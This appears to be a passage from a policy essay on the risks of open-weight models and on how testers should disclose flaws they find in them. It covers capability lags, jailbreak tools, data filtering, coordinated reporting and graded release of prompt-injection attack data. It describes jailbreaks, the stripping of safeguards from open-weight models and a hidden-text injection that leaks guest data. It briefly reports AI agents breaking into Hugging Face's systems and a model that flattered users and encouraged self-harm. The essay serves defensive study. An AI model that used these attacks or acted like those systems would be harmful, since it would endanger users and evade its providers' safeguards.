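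The trial also did not include an open-weight model. Participants used closed models with the safety filters turned off, so the results show what those models added beyond internet access. To find out what open weights add beyond closed models, researchers would need a third group using an open-weight model, and preferably a fourth using a closed model with its normal safeguards. Companies' own trials don't fill this gap because, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points out, they typically assess one model at a time.

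### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The strongest models have usually been closed. If an open-weight model with the same abilities follows a few months later, attackers can use those abilities without the provider's filters or monitoring. A longer delay gives defenders more time to prepare.

| Published | Abilities tested | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General, by Epoch AI | About 3 months |
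| May 2026 | General, by Epoch AI | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking, by AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking, by Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 the average gap on this index was eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

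AISI tested only hacking. It gave the models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack. One of the attacks had 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In the 32-step attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no defenders, so reaching a given step would probably be harder in a real company.

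AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed in its tests. This may not be a trend, because Epoch AI's later estimate for hacking is near the top of AISI's new range, and a single strong release can change the result.

A lag of months between open and closed models can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match them. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

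If a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability in April and open-weight models follow four to seven months later, defenders have until sometime between August and November to prepare. That may be enough time for a browser company to find and fix many of the flaws in its software, especially if it can use the closed model to look for them. The delay is much less helpful to a hospital that depends on old equipment and can't install updates without checking that the equipment still works.

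Open-weight models can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated an average cost of $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6, based on advertised prices. The saving might matter to a criminal who attacks thousands of small businesses and expects to succeed against only a few, though it would hardly matter to a government.

### Documented misuse

The clearest evidence of harm from open weights concerns images. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could already make such images with photo-editing software, but someone can adapt an open model to depict a particular person and share it with people who have no special skill. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual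 abuse.

These findings show that people will modify open weights for harmful purposes and share the results, but they don't measure how much harm open-weight language models do. The first part of this process is under way with language models. Casper and colleagues report that people have trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and cite research that found versions adapted for malicious tasks.

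The number of modified models is a poor measure of harm, because people also remove refusals in order to study them or to write violent fiction, and many of the models may have few users. Online discussion is weak evidence too. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant says hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. This shows interest in misusing the model, but not that anyone used it in an attack.

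People can misuse closed models too. Kapoor and colleagues mention a catalogue of attack techniques, many of which use closed models or other machine learning to find flaws in software. Some providers let customers train a closed model further through the service, and researchers have weakened safeguards this way.

Supporters of closed models argue that a provider can watch for misuse and ban the people responsible. This is an advantage, since a ban at least delays an attacker and may interrupt a crime. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that looking for flaws in software isn't necessarily misuse, so the provider may not be able to tell a thief from a company's security staff.

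Monitoring also affects which cases become known. A provider can count the accounts it bans and publish examples, but nobody can count what people do with a model on their own computers. Closed models could therefore account for most known cases even if criminals used open-weight models more, so a count of known cases can't show which kind of model does more harm.

### Testing tools and published attacks

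Tools such as garak and PyRIT are a harder case than a simple marking program, because they help people get past a model's safeguards. Computer security has long had similar tools. Kapoor and colleagues mention Metasploit, free software that tests a network's defences by attacking it, and fuzzers, which look for flaws by feeding a program large amounts of unusual input.

The marginal risk of garak depends on how much worse off criminals would be without it. Someone with an open-weight model has little need for a library of known jailbreaks, because he can remove the model's refusals instead. Someone attacking a closed model has to send the jailbreaks through the provider's service, where a large number of harmful requests may get him banned. The provider can also run garak and block whatever works. The second premise therefore looks weak for tools that repeat known attacks, though it is stronger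 for tools that generate new ones, especially if they need few attempts.

A collection of successful attacks can be more useful to an attacker than a tool, because somebody has already found attacks that work. Its usefulness depends on the target. Jailbreaks for a closed model are useful until the provider fixes the flaw. Jailbreaks for an open-weight model will always work on old copies, but they add little for an attacker who has the weights and can retrain the model. In a prompt injection, the attacker is trying to mislead somebody else's agent and can't retrain the model behind it, so a published injection that works on many companies' agents could add a good deal to an attacker's means until those companies have protected themselves.

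### Repairing a model after its release

The third premise, that nobody can recall a release, is true of all three kinds, but it matters little for a marking program. It matters more for weights, as Casper and colleagues illustrate with two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an updated version of the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done this for users of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

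OpenAI could still publish a corrected version of gpt-oss-120b, but a language model is harder to correct than ordinary software, where a programmer can usually fix a flaw by changing a few lines. Zingg and colleagues say that no lightweight method of repairing a language model is robust. Developers can give the model more safety training or try to remove specific knowledge from it, but sometimes this only makes the flaw harder to find. The only way to be certain that the flaw is gone is to retrain the model from the beginning, which costs too much to do for each flaw. Even a retrained model could give harmful answers, because it can produce text that was never in its training data.

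Distributing updates is another problem. A phone can install a security update overnight, but there is no established way to update copies of a model on private computers. Some users have also modified their copies, and an update might undo their changes or stop the model from working.

Zingg and colleagues add that the people who could install a fix may not want it. A bank installs security updates because it is the likely victim. Someone who uses a jailbroken model to plan an attack is not the victim, so he will keep the old version, and nobody becomes safer when honest users update theirs. This applies to jailbreaks but not to prompt injections, because a company whose agent gives away customer records has good reason to install the fix.

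### Defences before release

Developers can do little after they publish a model's weights, so the most important defences have to be in place before then. One is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and an attacker can't recover it just by removing refusals. Zingg and colleagues call this one of the few safeguards that remain robust after a release.

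O'Brien and colleagues tested a filter of this kind in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that it significantly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

Other results are mixed. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Results are hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. So far, filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science or engineering. It has not produced lasting safeguards for toxic language or narrower scientific topics. One possible reason is that a model needs many facts to become competent in virology but very few examples to learn to produce abuse.

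Filtering training data is least promising against hacking. Knowledge of how to secure a network includes much of what is needed to attack one, and Casper and colleagues describe separating the two as an open question. Users can also supply missing information by pasting a document into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. Filtering also conflicts with transparency, because someone who knows exactly how a filter works may find it easier to get harmful documents past it.

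A developer can also attack its own model before publishing it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the level the company classed as "High" risk. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

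Testing a model with its refusals removed is far more informative than testing it with them intact, because an attacker will remove them. But OpenAI was both the developer and the tester, and the result shows only what its researchers achieved in the time they had. They had better equipment than most attackers, but attackers can keep trying for years and use methods not yet invented in 2025. The tests also covered only two subjects.

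OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also compares gpt-oss with other open-weight models, and reports that one of them already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. This is an argument from marginal risk, and it is reasonable for one release, but a series of such releases can still add up to a large risk. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, avoids this problem as long as the developer doesn't move it.

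A third defence is to release a model in stages. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. This gave the partners a chance to find problems while Z.ai could still withhold the weights, but many organisations need much longer than two weeks to improve their security. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build the Firefox exploits.

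### Weighing the harm against the gain

The fourth premise, that the added harm exceeds the gain, is the hardest to test. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps aren't enough to establish whether it's true, because the steps leave out the benefits of a release and the downsides of withholding it. The steps also can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

Zingg and colleagues argue that openness favours the attacker when it comes to jailbreaks and prompt injections. Finding a flaw depends mainly on how much computing power someone is willing to use, and an attacker who will profit from the flaw may be willing to use more. A defender who finds a flaw often can't repair it, and the attacker can keep using the old version. They add that this may not matter much while models have limited abilities, but could as models become more powerful. The argument is persuasive for jailbreaks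 of highly capable models, but less so for the small open-weight models that many researchers study, which may contain little dangerous knowledge.

Defenders also use open-weight models to respond to attacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Banning users could not have prevented the attack, because the attackers were a closed developer's own agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

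Both may be right about different defenders. Hugging Face employs people who can start using a new model during an attack, and most hospitals don't. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for a model that makes attacks on slow-moving organisations much cheaper, and less plausible if those organisations get help before the weights are published.

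## Disclosure: which findings to publish, to whom and when

A tester who finds a flaw in a model must decide whether to publish it, which is a smaller version of a developer's decision about whether to release a model's weights. If she publishes the flaw, other people can check it and protect themselves, but someone may exploit it before they do. She has more options than the developer because she can publish only part of what she found, tell some people before others, or wait.

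### Four things a tester could publish

Suppose a researcher tests a hotel's booking agent and finds that text hidden in a guest's review can make the agent send other guests' details to a stranger. She could publish the result, that the attack worked in 12 of 100 trials. She could also publish the method (how she wrote and placed the text), the working attack (the text itself), or a dataset of every attempt and reply.

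| What she publishes | What other testers can do with it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Ask the hotel about it, but not check it | A hint about where to look |
| Method | Look for the same weakness in other agents | A head start, with details still to work out |
| Working attack | Repeat the test, and check whether a fix works | Something to use until the hotel fixes the flaw |
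| Full dataset | Rescore the answers, count the failures and train defences | Many attacks, and material for training software to write more |

Some results reveal the method used to get them. Anyone who reads that a model stops refusing requests when they are written in a rare language knows what to try. But if a tester publishes only the result, readers have to trust it without being able to check it, and outsiders object when developers ask for the same trust.

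### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) considers whether publishing AI research helps people misuse the technology more than it helps others prevent misuse. The research outputs it covers include insights, results, code, datasets, trained networks and finished tools.

One factor, called counterfactual possession, is whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it independently or by getting it from someone else. If they would have, publication gives them little and may help defenders a lot. This applies the idea of marginal risk to a piece of knowledge instead of a model.

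Another factor is whether a fix exists and can reach the people who need it. Publishing a flaw that has no fix mostly helps attackers, however many defenders read about it, whereas a flaw with an easy fix that installs automatically overnight is a problem for only a day or so.

Computer-security specialists have argued for decades about whether to publish software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing them often helps defenders more than attackers, but they doubt that AI researchers can assume the same of their own findings. A software company can usually write a patch, whereas some uses of AI exploit people or institutions. For example, if someone publishes a cheap way to imitate a voice, no patch will stop a grandfather from trusting a caller who sounds like his grandson. Banks and families can change their habits, but only slowly. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend that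 AI researchers learn from a wider range of fields instead of copying the rules of computer security.

They were writing about AI research in general, before chatbots became common products. The provider of a closed model can add a filter for all its users at once, which resembles a software patch. Their doubts therefore apply less to a flaw in a hosted chatbot than to a flaw in downloaded weights, which developers cannot reliably repair, or to a discovery about how AI can deceive people. Their framework also leaves out the benefits of publication unrelated to security, so it can't settle by itself whether to publish.

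### A simple model of the decision

A little algebra shows how these factors interact. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let L be the loss if attackers know about a flaw that nobody has fixed. Let r be the probability that they find it without help, and f the share of the exposure that people fix after publication. If the tester keeps the flaw secret, nobody fixes it and attackers find it with probability r, so the expected loss is rL. If she publishes it, attackers certainly know about it, but they can exploit only the part that remains unfixed, so the loss is (1 − f)L. Publication is better than secrecy when

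(1 − f)L < rL, or f + r > 1

Suppose r is 0.3, so the expected harm from keeping the flaw secret is 0.3L. If the flaw is in a closed model and the provider fixes 95% of the exposure, the expected harm from publishing is 0.05L, so she should publish. If the flaw is in an open-weight model that many people have copied and only 20% of the exposure gets fixed, the expected harm from publishing rises to 0.8L, so she should withhold the finding.

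She could also report the flaw privately to the developer, in which case attackers would have to find it themselves. If the developer then fixes a share g of the exposure, attackers can exploit only what remains, so the loss is r(1 − g)L.

| Case, with r = 0.3 | Secrecy | Publication | Private report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, developer acts on a private report (f = 0.95, g = 0.9) | 0.3L | 0.05L | 0.03L |
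| Closed model, developer ignores a private report (f = 0.95, g = 0) | 0.3L | 0.05L | 0.3L |
| Copied open weights (f = 0.2, g = 0.2) | 0.3L | 0.8L | 0.24L |

In this model, a private report is never worse than secrecy, and it is better than publication if the developer takes it seriously. If the developer ignores it, the tester achieves nothing. For the closed language model, a private report is better than publication only if the developer fixes more than about 83% of the exposure.

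This argument supports coordinated disclosure, in which a tester reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it later, usually after a deadline. The deadline gives the developer a reason to act. If it passes without a fix, publishing a flaw in a closed model reduces the expected loss from 0.3L to 0.05L, which gives the tester good reason to publish and makes her threat to do so credible.

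The threat to publish is much weaker for open weights. If the developer does nothing, publishing the flaw would raise the expected loss from 0.3L to 0.8L, so a developer who knows that the tester acts responsibly may expect her to stay quiet. The tester could instead publish only the result. Suppose this raises attackers' chance of finding the flaw from 0.3 to 0.4 but still gets a fifth of the exposure fixed. The expected loss is then 0.4 × 0.8L, or 0.32L, which is only slightly more than the 0.3L under secrecy, and users of the model are warned.

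In practice, r and f are hard to know. A tester who found a flaw in an afternoon should assume that others will find it too. If r were 0.9, publishing would be better than secrecy even for the copied weights, because 0.8L is less than 0.9L. The tester may also have an interest in publishing, since it brings her credit.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out time, but attackers may use a published flaw before anybody installs the fix. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that it used to take a month or two for someone to demonstrate how to exploit a newly published software flaw, and another month or two for criminals' ready-made kits to include it. He says this now takes hours or days. Attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of software flaws, and he sees no sign that this share is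 rising.

Faster attacks make it more valuable to warn the developer privately before publishing, because defenders can no longer count on a few weeks without attacks after a flaw is published. They also make a long deadline riskier, since attackers with the same AI tools may find the flaw while the developer is still working on it. A tester might therefore report the flaw privately with a short deadline, and extend it only if the developer shows her progress.

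The model also leaves out the value of publication to research. Someone studying why models obey hidden instructions needs to see the methods that work, including those that developers have already blocked. A published method may also help people defend against a family of attacks, but f covers only the repair of one flaw.

Private disclosure also doesn't provide public accountability. If ten testers privately report the same kind of flaw to a company, the public can't distinguish that company from one that received no reports. A regulator, or a hospital choosing a chatbot, would want to know about those reports.

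Many flaws can cause harm without an attacker. If a chatbot gives parents the wrong dose of a children's medicine, keeping the mistake secret protects only the developer. The tester should still tell the developer, who can fix it fastest, but she has little reason to wait before warning parents. Rules borrowed from computer security can be too cautious about publishing such findings.

### The proposal for coordinated flaw reporting

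A tester who has decided to report a flaw privately may still not know where to send the report. According to Stanford HAI, researchers in 2025 tended either to e-mail the developer, in which case the report might be lost, or to shame the company on social media, and neither reliably got the flaw fixed.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposed a better process. Longpre and Appel, two of the paper's 34 authors, summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Besides a safe harbor for researchers, the proposal has three main parts.

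A standard flaw report would give the system's name, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. Tags would help the developer decide what to fix first. For bad answers, the report should also include a statistical measure of how often they appear.

Software companies have long paid people to report security flaws, and some AI developers do too. Longpre and Appel want flaw bounties to cover safety and trustworthiness as well. They also want researchers to be able to report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer reproduces and fixes the flaw. Many companies offer only an e-mail address, which doesn't do this well.

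A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who needs it. Many flaws are transferable, meaning that an attack on one model also works on others, so a tester who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. To tell them all herself, she has to find every company that has built a product on an affected model, and that information often isn't public. She also has to persuade them to agree on a disclosure date, because a company that announces its fix early may reveal the flaw to people attacking its competitors.

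### What companies and institutions had adopted by late 2026

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source website that implements the standard report. The researchers developed it after consulting 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They first surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting flaws and incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most asked for the model but not its version or how the user had reached it, such as through a website, an API or another company's product. The researchers found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

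FLARE-AI requires only six answers, though a tester can fill in up to 30 fields. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. FLARE-AI doesn't accept reports about such images, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime, and directs people to the appropriate authorities. For other flaws, it produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The tester can download this report without leaving a copy on the site, or choose who should receive it.

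The flaw-reporting site was still a demonstration when it launched on July 1. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly from it. For the rest, the site produced a list of recipients and a file, which still helps anyone who would otherwise spend a day or more filling in forms. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research whether the system increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

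The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles software flaws, is the nearest existing equivalent to the proposed coordination center. It runs VINCE, a platform for reporting flaws and coordinating the response. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, where specialists review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give a flaw a CVE identifier, a standard reference number for looking up known flaws. This is a sensible way to start, since the center already has staff and experience. It is less clear how well a process designed for security flaws will work for other problems, such as a model that gives bad medical advice.

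Bounties have expanded, though with restrictions. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not conventional security flaws, such as hidden text that makes an agent leak a user's private information. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. This rule saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which a criminal could send to thousands of people. The programme also excludes jailbreaks in general, although OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they could directly harm users and there is a specific step it can take to fix them.

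OpenAI deals with the most dangerous jailbreaks in private. In July it announced a continuing programme that pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on all of its biological safety questions. OpenAI selects the participants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy about a working jailbreak of this kind is easy to defend, but it would be harder to defend if the agreement also stopped a participant from saying, a year later, that OpenAI had ignored her report. A deadline for fixing the flaw, after which participants could publish at least the result, would address this.

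Other AI companies may be further behind. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of vendors had disclosure policies that didn't mention AI. Another 39% dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive them. It also found that most incidents involved unsafe content, while vendors and researchers focused on technical vulnerabilities.

In the United States, the *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would direct NIST to set up a voluntary reporting programme, common definitions and a national database, according to the House Science Committee. A database could show whether the same flaws keep returning, which no company could tell from its own reports alone. But a voluntary programme would not require developers to fix the flaws.

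### Too many reports

If reporting flaws is made easier, more reports can arrive than anyone has time to read. Language models can now write a plausible report about a flaw that doesn't exist. The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports through its bounty programme in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, so reading them all would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours. Elastic now has an AI system assess reports first, though a person still makes the final decision. By the company's own figures, the system agrees with human engineers 85% of the time.

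Apple limited how many reports each researcher could submit. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* describes how Bynario, an Italian company, used ChatGPT to find a serious flaw in Apple's Mac software but couldn't report it because it had reached the limit. Apple later contacted the company. In the model above, g was zero for a while, even though nobody at Apple had decided to ignore the flaw.

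Both cases concern ordinary software, but reports about chatbots may be even easier to fake because a bad answer is only text. If a system sends a fake report to a dozen developers, each of them could waste time checking it. A coordination center could instead check each report once and forward only those it confirms. This would save the developers' time, but the center would need enough staff, and it may be busy. CyberScoop reports that the White House is also using VINCE to collect outside reports of software flaws that people find with AI.

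Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a center would also attract thieves, because it would hold details of unfixed flaws. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not keeping reports, but the organisations that receive them must keep them at least until the flaws are fixed. A center could ask for the working attack only when a developer needs it to reproduce the flaw, and delete it afterwards.

### Graded release of attack data

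The organisers of the prompt-injection competition published in March 2026 had thousands of successful attacks to disclose rather than a single flaw, and they gave different parts of the data to different people.

| Who | What they can get |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The testing software without the attack texts, and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open-weight model |
| Anyone who asks | A test against a selection of the successful attacks, which the organisers offer to run |
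| Developers who took part | All the data on their own models and on the open-weight models |
| The British and American government institutes | All the data |

Dziemian and colleagues also described the most widely effective attacks only in general terms. Researchers can therefore use the public software to try their own attacks on any model, but they can't download the best ones.

The organisers had a good reason to publish attacks on Qwen and withhold those on stronger models, because an attack that breaks a strong model is likely to work on weaker ones too, which makes it more useful to an attacker. When the organisers repeated the selected attacks on all the models, the 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

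The 95 published attacks had also failed on every closed model in the follow-up test. This makes them less dangerous, but not harmless, because an attack that fails once may work on another try. The rule protected users of closed models, whose providers can respond quickly, but not users of other open-weight models, who may wait much longer for a fix. Some of the attacks might work on those models. But attacks that only work on weak models are often simple, so attackers could probably have found similar ones themselves.

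The organisers also limit which private data each developer receives. A developer gets attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, but not those that broke a competitor's closed model, even though the attacks that broke the strongest closed models were the most likely to work on other models. The government institutes have the complete data and could warn the developers. CAISI, the American institute, says it will use the data to improve its own security tests and to advise on future competitions, but doesn't mention passing attacks on to other companies. A coordination center could do this.

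### Gatekeepers again

Supporters of openness can object that graded release brings back the dependence it was supposed to end. A researcher who wants to study the best attacks has to ask Gray Swan, which sells protection against them. If Gray Swan runs the test for her, she gets a score but can't read the attacks or judge whether each one succeeded. Kenya's AI Safety Institute would have to ask too, while its British and American counterparts already have everything. A well-known university would probably get an answer more easily than an independent tester.

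The objection is partly right, but publishing everything can also harm people. If the organisers had done so on the first day, criminals could have tried thousands of working attacks on companies that had never heard of the competition. Those companies' customers hadn't agreed to take that risk for research. Outsiders also keep some independence because the software is public. A group of universities could use it to run its own competition and publish the results without asking Gray Swan for anything.

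That reply justifies withholding attacks that still work, but not withholding them forever or letting one company decide who sees them. Organisers could publish the rules for access, have someone without a commercial interest apply them, and report how many requests they refused and why. They could also let approved outside researchers read the attacks under supervision to check the scoring.

They should also set a date for releasing the rest. The organisers of the March competition gave none when they described the release. For attacks on closed models, they could publish a few months after the developers receive the data, with a short extension for any developer that shows it needs one. Some copies of an open-weight model may never be fixed, so they could publish attacks on these models once few people still use the affected version, or once similar attacks are already circulating and secrecy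 no longer protects anyone.
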